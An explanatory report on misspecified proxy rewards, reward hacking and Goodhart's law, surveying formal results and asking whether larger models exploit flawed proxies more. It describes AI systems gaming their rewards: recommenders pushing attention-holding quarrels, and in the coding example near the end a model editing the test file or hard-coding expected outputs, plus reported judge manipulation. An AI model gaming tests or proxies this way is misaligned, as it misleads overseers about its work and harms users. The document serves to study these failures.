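# Misspecified proxy rewards, and whether more complex models make them worse

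## What is a proxy reward, and when is it misspecified?

A *proxy reward* is a measurable score that developers train a machine-learning system to raise because they cannot measure what they want or cannot write it down in full. Suppose the operators of a video service want satisfied viewers. Their server logs record how many minutes each person watched but not whether they were satisfied, so the engineers train the recommender on watch time. Watch time is the proxy reward. Satisfaction is the *true reward*, a score for what the designers or users want, which usually nobody observes during training. The recommender is the *policy*, the model being trained, viewed as a rule that maps situations to actions. In this case, it maps a viewer and the time of day to the next video. A language model's policy maps prompts to answers.

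Watch time is a sensible proxy for user satisfaction, since people mostly watch longer when they like what they see. But some videos, such as a quarrel or a cliffhanger that never resolves, hold people's attention without pleasing them. A recommender that promotes these videos to increase watch time is *reward hacking*, which means raising the proxy reward through behaviour that fails to serve the true reward or harms it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) use the same example in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* and report, citing earlier work by Stray, that YouTube overemphasised watch time and harmed user satisfaction. They say designers accept this risk because the proxy is easier to measure or optimise than the true reward.

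Training repeats a loop. The policy takes an action, such as recommending a video, and the proxy scores it by the number of minutes watched. An update rule then changes the model's parameters slightly so that high-scoring actions become more likely in similar situations. Because the loop doesn't use the true reward, eleven minutes of a good documentary and eleven minutes of a quarrel produce the same update.

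*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) treats optimisation as a search through a sequence of candidate policies that tends towards higher proxy reward. The true reward can fall during the search even if the search never reaches the best possible policy or a local optimum.

### When the two scores disagree

A proxy's scores can differ from the true reward's without doing any damage. For example, doubling every score leaves the ranking of outputs unchanged. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), therefore defines a proxy as misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the true reward's ranking of outputs.

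Even a proxy that ranks outcomes differently from the true reward may be harmless. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic ranks a clean attic (1) above a clean bedroom and kitchen together (0), but the owner prefers the bedroom and kitchen (2 against 1). Skalse and colleagues call a pair of rewards *hackable* when, as here, the proxy and the true reward rank two policies in strictly opposite orders. If the proxy instead rewards both the attic and the bedroom, it is still misspecified, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean kitchen and the owner values them equally. But no change of cleaning plan that raises this proxy can lower the owner's score, so the pair is unhackable.

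That safety depends on the robot either always cleaning a given room or never cleaning it. If the robot can also clean the attic on half of all days, the proxy gives that plan a value of 0.5 and gives cleaning only the kitchen, every day, a value of 0. The owner's values are 0.5 and 1, so the proxy favors the plan the owner likes less. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that once policies may act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks all policies equally. By this standard nearly every proxy in use is hackable, which means that harm is possible but doesn't show how likely it is.

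To capture the cases people worry about, *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions produced by a *base policy*, meaning some ordinary way of behaving. In a traffic simulation, average speed qualifies as a proxy for short commutes because the two are correlated under normal human driving. The negative of the true reward does not qualify, since optimising it would make things worse but no one would mistake it for a stand-in. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and calls it less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. Suppose that training first raises the true reward and then lowers it, but never below its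 starting level. The fall shows that the proxy is hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition, but no reward hacking has occurred under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

Pan and colleagues sort their examples of misspecified proxies into three kinds, which traffic can again illustrate. A proxy may contain the right ingredients in the wrong proportions, for instance by penalizing acceleration, and hence carbon emissions, too little (misweighting). It may replace the quantity that matters with a different one meant to capture the same idea, such as average speed for commute time (ontological misspecification). Using watch time in place of satisfaction is also a misspecification of this kind. Or the proxy may measure the right thing in too small an area, as when a city monitors speed only on its highways, which can push congestion onto local streets (scope).

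### Learned rewards, best-of-n and KL divergence

Nobody can write a formula for the helpfulness of an answer, as an engineer can for average speed, so developers of language models learn the reward from examples. People read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A *reward model* trains on many such comparisons to predict which answer a judge would prefer, and it outputs a single number for each answer. Training a policy on a reward learned from human judgements is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Developers sometimes replace the people with an AI judge or a programmatic check such as a unit test. Wang and colleagues treat all of these as proxies. An AI judge passes on its own blind spots, and a check on the final answer doesn't test how the model reached it.

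*Best-of-n* sampling also raises a reward model's score without further training. The policy produces n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. A larger n means stronger selection on the proxy.

Researchers use the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) to compare how far different amounts of training or selection have moved a model from its starting policy. For each answer the new policy gives, they divide its probability under the new policy by its probability under the starting policy. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed. RLHF commonly subtracts a multiple of it from the reward to penalize moving away from the starting policy.

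For best-of-n the literature uses a simple formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Suppose we rank all the answers that the starting policy might give by proxy score and label each with its percentile u, between 0 and 1. A random answer is equally likely to fall at any percentile, whereas the best of n answers has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is concentrated near the top. That density is also the ratio of new to old probability, so the KL divergence is the average of its logarithm over the winning answers, or log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. At n = 1,000 this is 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) rounds to 6. At n = 60,000 it is only about 10 nats.

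Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound, not an equality as earlier papers had claimed. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists the same bound. The percentile argument assumes that the possible answers form a continuum. If a model has only two equally likely answers, the true divergence stays below log 2 (about 0.69 nats) however large n grows, while the formula increases without limit. The error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely answer. So the formula is nearly exact when the n draws are unlikely to repeat an answer, as one would expect with long free-text answers and moderate n.

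Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable amount of optimisation. A policy can also drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases the divergence without changing either score. They conclude that KL divergence is a reasonable measure of optimisation within one method but a poor way to compare two methods.

### Goodhart's law

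The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, writing that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone tries to use it for control. The idea is now usually stated more bluntly as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Several different mechanisms can produce the collapse. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four.

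- *Regressional*: whoever selects on an imperfect proxy also selects on its error. The pupil with the top mark in a large year group is probably able, and probably had some luck on the day as well.
- *Extremal*: selection pushes the system into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speeds that its makers designed it for.
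- *Causal*: someone intervenes on the proxy in a way that bypasses the goal. A teacher who alters the test scores raises the scores and teaches nobody anything.
- *Adversarial*: another party, with goals of its own, exploits the proxy. In a story that Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly legendary, the authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money.

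With learned rewards, a single symptom can have more than one of these causes. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. Longer answers may really have been better throughout the reward model's training data, and the model extended the pattern to lengths where it fails (extremal). Or informative answers may tend to be both long and good, so that padding adds length without information (causal). Either way the policy writes too much, and we can't tell which cause is responsible from the overlong answer alone. Gao and colleagues set aside the adversarial variant because they thought the models of 2022 were not powerful enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and they warned that their results might not hold for models that were. Four years later, Wang and colleagues include manipulating judges and rewriting tests among the known forms of reward hacking, so that exclusion is now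 out of date.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to Garrabrant's earlier version of the taxonomy, objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful and that regressional error does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection has some merit. Selecting on a noisy proxy tends to produce a winner that is worse than its score suggests, but a higher score can still mean a better result on average, whereas the original law describes a regularity that collapses.

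### Capacity, capability and optimisation pressure

Manheim and Garrabrant also note that the importance of these effects depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy. "Power" can mean several things here, and answering whether more complex models make misspecification worse requires distinguishing them. *Capacity* is how complex a function a model can represent, usually measured by the number of parameters. *Capability* is what the system can do in practice, which depends on capacity but also on training, tools and time to search. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard someone optimises the proxy, for example through more training steps or a larger n.

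Optimization pressure, capability and capacity can change separately. Raising n from 10 to 1,000 in best-of-n sampling increases the pressure on the reward model without changing the policy's parameters. Giving a model a web browser extends its capability without adding capacity. A large network that has barely trained has high capacity but little capability. In experiments the three often change together, and some definitions combine them. Pan and colleagues define "optimization power" as the effective search space of policies open to an agent, as set by model size, training steps, action space and observation space. They varied these one at a time, and they note that parameter count is only a stand-in for capability, since larger models do not always make more capable agents. A finding about "more powerful agents" may therefore be about model size, longer training or better sensors.

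In RLHF, the policy and the reward model each have their own capacity, measured here by parameter count. A larger policy might be better at finding the proxy's mistakes, while a larger reward model might make fewer of them, so "scaling up" could plausibly make the problem worse or better. With a hand-written proxy such as watch time, only the policy can be scaled up. Gao and colleagues varied the two models separately. They held the policy at 1.2 billion parameters while varying the reward model from 3 million to 3 billion, and in other runs kept the reward model fixed and compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion. Earlier work by Bai and colleagues enlarged both models together, so a trend in those results can't be attributed to either one alone.

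### A wrong proxy or a wrong goal

A system can also pursue the wrong goal when its reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes programs that competently pursue an undesired goal in new situations, although that goal led to good performance throughout training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of a game agent that is rewarded if and only if it collects a coin. During training the coin is always at the end of the level, so the agent learns to go to the end of the level and runs past the coin when it is placed elsewhere.

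The survey by Wang and colleagues lists goal misgeneralisation among the "synonymous or closely related" names for reward hacking, but it is useful to distinguish the two by the score the training reward would give the bad behaviour. The agent that runs past the coin earns nothing, so the reward was right and the policy learned the wrong goal from it. The recommender that fills an evening with quarrels earns a high score, because the reward itself is wrong. Both failures can happen in one system, but the remedies differ. More varied training levels would help the coin collector, whereas more varied viewers would only teach the recommender to hold the attention of a wider range of people. This report is about the recommender's kind of failure, and whether greater model capacity makes it worse.

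## Why can raising a proxy lower the thing it stands for?

A recommender trained to increase watch time can do so by finding videos people enjoy more, but also by cutting variety or showing more quarrels. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modeled mathematically what happens when the harmless ways to raise the proxy run out, and proved that under certain conditions the true reward must eventually fall.

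### Omitted attributes and a limited budget

In their model, a state of the world is a list of numbers called attributes, each measuring something people value. The true reward, which they call utility, rises whenever any one attribute rises. A cost function also rises with every attribute, and because resources are limited, only states whose cost stays within a fixed limit are feasible. Each attribute has a lower bound. The designer gives the system a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and leaves out the rest. The system then changes the world step by step, through feasible states only, until the proxy approaches its highest feasible value.

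Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. In a simplified version, each unit of any attribute uses one unit of a budget of 12. The true reward is the sum of the natural logarithms of all four attributes, so each extra unit of an attribute adds less than the one before. The proxy is the sum of the logarithms of only revenue and engagement quality.

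| State (revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being) | Budget used | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | 8 | 1.39 | 2.77 |
| (4, 4, 2, 2) | 12 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| (5, 5, 1, 1) | 12 | 3.22 | 3.22 |
| (5.9, 5.9, 0.1, 0.1) | 12 | 3.55 | −1.06 |

The first step spends four unused units of budget, so both scores rise. After that the budget is exhausted, and every further unit of revenue or engagement must be taken from diversity or well-being. At (4, 4, 2, 2), a small transfer adds 1/4 per unit to the true reward through the attribute that grows and subtracts 1/2 per unit through the one that shrinks, so the true reward falls from the first transfer. The losses accelerate because the logarithm drops without limit as an attribute approaches zero. The best way to spend the budget is (3, 3, 3, 3), with a true reward of 4.39, but its proxy score is only 2.20, lower than in any of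 the last three states in the table.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove two results about such cases. First, if the process settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy leaves out ends at its lower bound. If diversity were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it slightly and spend the freed budget on revenue. That would raise the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

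An attribute at its minimum is only sometimes a disaster, and their main theorem gives a condition under which it becomes one. The condition is that for any level of true reward, however low, the set of states that are within the budget and reach at least that level is *compact*. Roughly, this means that anyone who keeps moving the world in one direction eventually reaches a state that is either over budget or worse than the chosen level. If the condition holds, optimising any proxy that omits something eventually pushes the true reward down to the chosen level or below, provided that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The converse also holds, in that without compactness there is no such guarantee for every proxy.

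In the four-attribute example, suppose diversity and well-being can't drop below some floor *f*. The process then ends at (6 − *f*, 6 − *f*, *f*, *f*), which is worse than the starting state if *f* is less than about 0.76. With a floor of 1, it ends at (5, 5, 1, 1), which is worse than the peak but better than the start.

The theorem holds whatever route the optimiser takes, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that its condition is met in a common situation, diminishing returns. They define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the change in true reward per unit of resource spent on it. If the sensitivity of every attribute shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, then (with some technical conditions) the set is compact. In their simulation, the true reward is a plain sum and the budget limits the sum of squares. The true reward rose at first, levelled off and then fell, and it ended below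 its starting value for every pair of attributes they tried as the proxy.

### Does the model assume its conclusion?

The conclusion depends heavily on the cost function. Because cost rises with every attribute, reducing an omitted attribute always frees resources for the proxy. This assumption rules out cases where reducing an omitted attribute also lowers the proxy, which can happen when real attributes depend on each other. For example, people may keep returning to a community because they enjoy it, in which case a recommender optimising long-run watch time would lose minutes by letting well-being collapse.

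This objection undermines the claim that omitted attributes fall all the way to their minimum, but I don't think it removes the problem the theorem describes. Dependence protects an omitted attribute only up to the point where more of it stops helping the proxy. The recommender would keep only as much well-being as serves watch time, which may be much less than viewers want.

The theorem also concerns the long run and does not estimate how soon the fall begins. The only measure of power in the model is how far the optimisation has gone. An optimiser too weak to find the harmful trades would stop near (4, 4, 2, 2), as one would expect if it is hard at low capability to raise some valued things at the expense of others.

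Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, a forthcoming philosophy paper, accepts the model but argues that compactness is the wrong condition, partly because it is too weak. It leads to harm only if the lower bounds are low. In Neth's example, two valued features, *x* and *y*, cannot go below zero. The true reward is *x* + *y*, the proxy is *x* alone, and the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Maximising the proxy leads to about (4.25, 0), with a true reward of 4.25. Someone who starts at (3, 3) loses and someone who starts at (2, 2) gains slightly, although compactness holds in both cases. Even the second person may miss a better outcome, because if the optimiser uses up the slack first, the true reward rises from 4 to 6 before falling to 4.25.

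Neth also objects that compactness is too strong, because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. Compressing the true reward onto a scale from 0 to 1 changes neither the ranking of states nor the final state the proxy leads to, but compactness no longer holds. This objection seems right, because a proxy can do serious harm even when the scale has a lower limit and outcomes can't be "arbitrarily bad".

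Neth proposes two replacements:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every feasible state with the highest true reward, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. It follows that maximising the proxy misses the best outcome.
- *Actual Balance*: some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. It follows that maximising the proxy ends below the starting point.

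The four-attribute example satisfies Actual Balance if the floor is 0.1. The best feasible state with diversity at 0.1 divides the remaining budget equally among the other three attributes and has a true reward of 1.83, less than the initial 2.77. With a floor of 1, the best such state has a true reward of 3.90, so the condition fails, and the process ends with a higher true reward than it started with.

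Actual Balance comes close to restating the conclusion. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first result, the omitted features already end up at their minimum, and Actual Balance adds the assumption that any such state is worse than today's. Its advantage is that people can judge it case by case, for example by asking whether a video service with no diversity at all would be worse than the present one, however much revenue it earned. But both of Neth's conditions still rely on that first result, which requires a cost function that always rises, so the objection about dependence between attributes applies to them too.

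Neth also points out that the first result doesn't require the true reward to rise with the attributes in the proxy, so it covers proxies with no value of their own. For example, revenue might matter only because it tends to accompany satisfaction. If satisfaction uses up resources that could produce revenue, maximising revenue drives satisfaction to its minimum and the correlation between them disappears.

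Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the damage is avoidable in principle. If the system holds the omitted attributes constant, every gain in a suitably chosen proxy also raises the true reward. If people also keep changing the proxy so that it always covers the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, the process converges on the best feasible state. In the example, the state moves from (4, 4, 2, 2) to (3, 3, 3, 3). Neth replies that this requires someone to measure every attribute and how much it matters, and that people use proxies because they can't do that.

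### Random error

A proxy can also cover everything of value and still contain random error. Let V be the true reward of an answer, X the error, and U = V + X the proxy score. Suppose V and X are independent and normally distributed, V has mean μ, and the error averages zero. The expected true reward of an answer with proxy score u is then

E[V | U = u] = μ + (σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²)) × (u − μ)

where σ_V² and σ_X² are the variances of the true reward and the error. If the variances are equal, the fraction is one half, and an answer whose proxy score is 4 above the mean has an expected true reward 2 above it. The other 2 points are luck. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law.

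The slope in the formula is always positive, so normal error of this kind never makes the average true reward fall. If both variances are 1, the best of 10 answers by proxy score is on average 2.18 above the mean in proxy score and 1.09 above it in true reward. For the best of 1,000, the figures are 4.58 and 2.29. Choosing from more answers widens the gap between proxy score and true reward, but both keep rising.

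A weaker guarantee holds for any distribution of error, as long as the error is independent of the true reward. An answer with a higher true reward needs less error in its favor to reach a given proxy score, so the answers that score above any threshold have, on average, at least as high a true reward as the answers as a whole. Selecting on such a proxy may not raise the average true reward, but it can't lower it below its starting level. The average can still rise and then fall back as the threshold increases.

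El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that whether this happens depends on the *tail* of the error, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. They study how proxy and goal are correlated among the candidates with the highest proxy scores, as that top fraction shrinks. When both goal and error are normally distributed, the correlation fades to zero extremely slowly. It fades because the scores in a thin top slice are close together, and the expected goal keeps rising. When the goal is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the expected goal reaches a plateau, so further selection is useless. They call this a weak Goodhart's law.

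If the error instead follows a power law, under which extreme values are much more common, the expected goal rises as selection tightens, peaks, and then falls back to the value it had without selection. Among the highest scores, proxy and goal are negatively correlated, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call a strong Goodhart's law. This happens because the average amount by which a power-law error exceeds a threshold is proportional to that threshold. Suppose candidates need a score of at least 10 to be selected, and the error's density falls as the power 3.5. A worthless candidate (goal 0) needs an error of at least 10, and those selected score 16.7 on average. An excellent candidate (goal 1) needs an error of only 9, and those selected score 16 on average, so the worse candidates score higher on average among those selected.

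For a bounded goal with power-law error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how strictly to select by the proxy, based on its correlation with the goal across all candidates. With a correlation of 0.9, selection may become harmful once it is stricter than about the top half. With 0.99, the limit is about the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. These figures shouldn't be applied to other distributions. In one of their examples, where the goal also followed a power law but with a thinner tail than the error's, the harm appeared only at around the top one in four million. When the goal has the thicker tail, the proxy becomes an excellent guide at the extreme, because the highest scores come mostly from real quality.

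### Heavy tails and KL divergence

RLHF uses a KL penalty in the hope that a policy kept close to its starting point can't exploit the reward model's errors very much. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this hope fails if the proxy's scores are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of a score above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Then for any target score, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some policy has an average proxy score above the target and a KL divergence below the limit.

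Suppose, for example, that under the starting policy the probability of a proxy score above t is 1/t² for every t ≥ 1. The average score is then 2. Only one answer in a trillion scores above a million, and those answers average two million. If a new policy produces them with probability 0.001 and otherwise behaves as before, the average proxy score rises by about 0.001 × 2,000,000 = 2,000. The KL divergence from the starting policy is about 0.02 nats. The high-scoring answers contribute 0.001 × ln(0.001/10⁻¹²) ≈ 0.021, and the slightly lower probability of all other answers subtracts about 0.001.

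More extreme answers raise the average score even more per nat of divergence. With a threshold of a billion and an extra weight of 0.00001, the average rises by about 20,000 for 0.0003 nats. The score grows in proportion to the threshold, but the divergence grows only with its logarithm, so the policy can use a much smaller weight and still gain more per nat. If scores are normally distributed, by contrast, a divergence of 0.02 nats can raise the average by at most 0.2 standard deviations.

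The policy in this example gives the same answers as before 99.9% of the time. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average can therefore barely change, and as the divergence approaches zero, that average approaches a value no higher than the starting policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart," which sounds worse than the result. The theorem establishes only that a policy can get an enormous proxy score without improving the true reward at all.

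The theorem also shows only that such policies exist. In the example, a training run that learns from its own samples would have to produce about a trillion answers to find one that scores above a million. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the training dynamics and that a policy with almost no divergence is not the most likely outcome.

They also tested whether real reward models have heavy tails, using one built on a 1.4-billion-parameter model and another with 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 sequences written by a chat model, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. When they searched for inputs with unusually high scores, the best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. It was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats and raise the average score by only about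 0.02. Kwa and colleagues caution that they searched a tiny part of the input space and that future reward models could have heavier tails. The models they tested are also small and old by the standards of 2026.

### When the error depends on the true reward

The KL theorem doesn't require the error to be independent of the true reward, but the reassuring results about light tails do. For example, Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent, its tail falls off faster than any exponential, and the true reward has no upper limit, then raising the minimum proxy reward required increases the expected true reward without limit.

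They also show how easily this breaks down. Let the true reward be normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Add normal error with variance 4 to answers whose true reward lies between −1 and 1, and no error to the rest. The proxy is now exact for the best answers, and only mediocre answers can score above their true reward. As the bar rises, nearly all the answers that clear it come from the mediocre group, so the expected true reward approaches a limit. Kwa and colleagues give this limit as 0. It appears to be 1 instead, since answers near the top of the mediocre group need the least error to clear the bar, but the expected true reward stops growing in either case.

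Dependence can also make the true reward fall below its starting level, even when every distribution is normal. Suppose 99% of a service's videos are ordinary ones that satisfy viewers, with watch times averaging 10 minutes and a standard deviation of 2. The other 1% are quarrels that leave viewers dissatisfied. Their watch times average 8 minutes with a standard deviation of 4, because most people leave early and a few can't stop watching. Gentle selection for watch time helps, since only 0.6% of videos watched for more than 9 minutes are quarrels. But quarrels make up 98% of videos watched for more than 20 minutes.

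The assumption of independence looks unrealistic for most proxies that people worry about, because the behaviour that inflates the score often also does the harm. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this dependence explains why earlier experiments found overoptimisation with reward models whose scores appear to be light-tailed.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an extreme case in which the proxy's error has a heavier tail where the goal is worse, even though the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of the goal. As selection on the proxy becomes stricter, the selected options come from ever worse levels of the goal, and the expected goal falls without limit.

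El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender whose users grow attached to whatever they have already watched. The proxy underestimated this attachment but had a 0.8 correlation with the true score across 100,000 versions of the algorithm. The version with the highest proxy score, 61,099, had a true score of 986, while the highest true score was 56,539. They don't present the simulation as compelling evidence about real systems, and its scoring formula makes extreme results likely, since a single almost perfect recommendation can score up to 100,000 points. It does show that a high correlation across ordinary candidates gives little protection against a bad choice when someone picks the single top scorer.

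### Why almost every proxy is hackable

The models above describe particular kinds of flaw, but Skalse and colleagues proved a theorem that applies to nearly every proxy when policies may act at random. Their example of a cleaning robot shows why.

In the earlier example, the owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. Both rewards are highest when the robot cleans everything and lowest when it cleans nothing, and the robot can reach any score in between by cleaning everything on some fraction of days and nothing on the others. Cleaning only the kitchen every day has a true reward of 1, the same as cleaning everything on a third of days, but a proxy score of 0, the same as never cleaning. Switching from the kitchen plan to cleaning everything on any fraction of days between zero and a third therefore raises the proxy score and lowers the true reward.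 If the fraction is a sixth, for example, the proxy score rises from 0 to 0.33 and the true reward falls from 1 to 0.5.

The same construction works whenever the two rewards place some policy at different points between worst and best. It fails only if they place every policy at the same point, in which case they rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues extend the result to policies that choose independently at each step, where the mixing argument needs more mathematics. The result also holds if we consider only policies that nearly maximise the proxy, or only policies that behave almost deterministically, because both sets still allow small continuous changes.

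With a finite list of policies, however, some imperfect but unhackable proxy always exists. If the robot must either always or never clean each room, and the true values of the rooms are 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts every room equally is unhackable. If the third room is worth 3 instead, the proxy favours cleaning the first two rooms over cleaning only the third, although the third is worth more than the other two combined.

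Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, because it treats a proxy as hackable even if its only disagreement with the true reward involves a policy that training would never find. Their example is an agent that would have to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. How often optimisation goes wrong depends on which policies the optimiser passes through.

### The geometry of a rise and fall

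In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) describe that path geometrically. They represent a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, counting later steps less. The policy's value is the sum of each frequency times the corresponding reward. Each policy is a point in space, the possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, and each reward is a direction in which value increases. The angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's measures how much the two disagree. At zero degrees, they rank all policies identically.

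Three numbers describe the cleaning robot's behavior: the fractions of days on which it cleans the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. Suppose it has time for an average of 1.5 rooms a day, starts at (0.2, 0.5, 0.5), and trains on a proxy that counts only the attic. The owner values cleaning the attic at 1 and each of the other rooms at 2. The angle between the proxy reward and the owner's reward is about 70 degrees.

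At first the robot has time to spare, so it cleans the attic more often without neglecting anything else. The true reward rises from 2.2 to 2.5 as the robot moves to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). There it reaches the time limit, which is one of the flat faces of the solid. The steepest way to raise the proxy is now to move along that face, cleaning the attic more and the other rooms less. This path ends at (1, 0.25, 0.25), where the true reward is 2.0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's budget plays the same role as this face.

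The true reward doesn't always fall when the path reaches a face. If the owner values the bedroom and kitchen at only 0.4 each, the angle is about 30 degrees, and the true reward rises the whole way, from 0.6 to 0.9 to 1.2. Karwowski and colleagues show more generally that when the angle is below 90 degrees and the starting policy is away from the boundary, the true reward must rise at first. Each new face turns the path further from the proxy's original direction, and each turn may make the true reward fall. A fall is therefore more likely with more optimisation pressure or a larger angle.

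They tested how often this happens in small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and randomly generated environments with up to 512 states. For each world they drew two random rewards, used one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make a series of proxies. They then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments the true reward rose and then fell. That figure depends on the worlds and rewards they sampled, so it doesn't estimate how often real proxies fail, but it does show that a fall is neither rare nor inevitable even when nobody designs the proxy to go wrong.

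A developer who can put an upper bound on the angle can also use it to decide when to stop. Karwowski and colleagues prove that continuing is safe as long as the proxy's gain per unit of distance stays above the length of the proxy's direction times the sine of that bound. For the robot, the gain is 1 before it reaches the time limit and 0.82 afterwards. With a bound of 70 degrees, the sine is 0.94, so the robot stops at the time limit, where the true reward is highest. With a bound of 30 degrees, the sine is 0.5, so it can continue past the limit.

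*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) groups this work with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's as research on limiting optimisation power. The rule prevented every fall in Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, but it has to guard against the worst true reward that the angle allows. A developer who knew only that the angle was at most 70 degrees would stop the robot at the time limit even if the real angle was 30, and would lose a quarter of the available reward. In the experiments, stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment.

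## Why might a larger model exploit a proxy more, or less?

A larger network can usually represent every policy that a smaller one of the same design can, because one can copy the smaller network into it and set the extra connections to zero. The best proxy score it can reach is therefore at least as high as the smaller network's. But the true reward at that score may be higher or lower than the true reward at the smaller network's best proxy score.

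Suppose a coding model's proxy reward is how many of 10 tests its program passes, and the true reward is how useful the program is, scored out of 10. Each policy then has a pair of scores (proxy, true).

| Task | Small model can reach | Large model can also reach | True reward at the best proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | honest work (8, 8) | editing the test file (10, 1) | falls from 8 to 1 |
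| Hard | honest attempt (3, 3), hard-coding nine expected outputs (9, 2) | a full solution (10, 10) | rises from 2 to 10 |

In the first case, only the large model can find the exploit. In the second, the small model exploits the proxy because it can't do the task, while the large model can do the task without the exploit.

Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, hackability can only get worse as a model grows. If the proxy and the true reward rank two policies in opposite orders, adding more policies doesn't remove that pair. The hard task is hackable at both model sizes, yet the larger model produces the best possible result.

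The theorem that nearly every proxy is hackable applies only when the set of policies fills some region of the space of all policies. If a network has fewer parameters than that space has dimensions, its policies form only a thin surface within the space. Skalse and colleagues show that some thin sets allow an imperfect but unhackable proxy while others don't. In a tiny simulated world, a proxy that is unhackable for a small network could therefore be hackable for a larger one. Language models have far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts, so even the largest models have thin policy sets, and the theorem applies to neither large models nor small ones.

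For finite sets, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the earlier guarantee that such a proxy always exists. The guarantee holds only if the policies, described by how often they take each action in each situation, don't all lie on one line. Along a line, every reward rises, falls or stays constant, so two rewards that both vary must rank the policies in the same order or in reverse order.

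### The shrinking margin of error

The things people value tend to rise and fall together across behaviours that are easy to find. A weak recommender that learns only which broad categories are popular will raise watch time mostly by showing people what they like. To raise watch time while lowering satisfaction, it would have to learn which quarrels each viewer can't stop watching, which takes more capability. This argument implies that a flawed proxy still leads to good results if its error is small enough, but that the tolerable error shrinks as capability grows. A proxy that worked well for years can therefore start to do harm although nobody has changed it.

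We can quantify this with the earlier example of the video service, where quarrels have a lower average watch time than ordinary videos but a wider spread. Suppose the operators will tolerate up to 10% quarrels among the recommended videos. If the recommender is only good enough to find videos that people watch for more than 9 minutes, it stays within the limit as long as quarrels make up no more than 16% of the catalogue. If it can find videos watched for more than 14 minutes, quarrels can make up no more than 3.6% of the catalogue. If it can find videos watched for more than 20 minutes, they can make up no more than about one video in 42,000.

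How quickly the margin shrinks depends on how heavy-tailed the proxy's error is. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies this point to the choice of a network's parameters.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, also expect more capable models to exploit subtler gaps. In their example, a model writes a sophisticated program that passes every test and performs very well on benchmarks, but has a bug on an input that nobody tested. Optimising an incomplete criterion can lead to this even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

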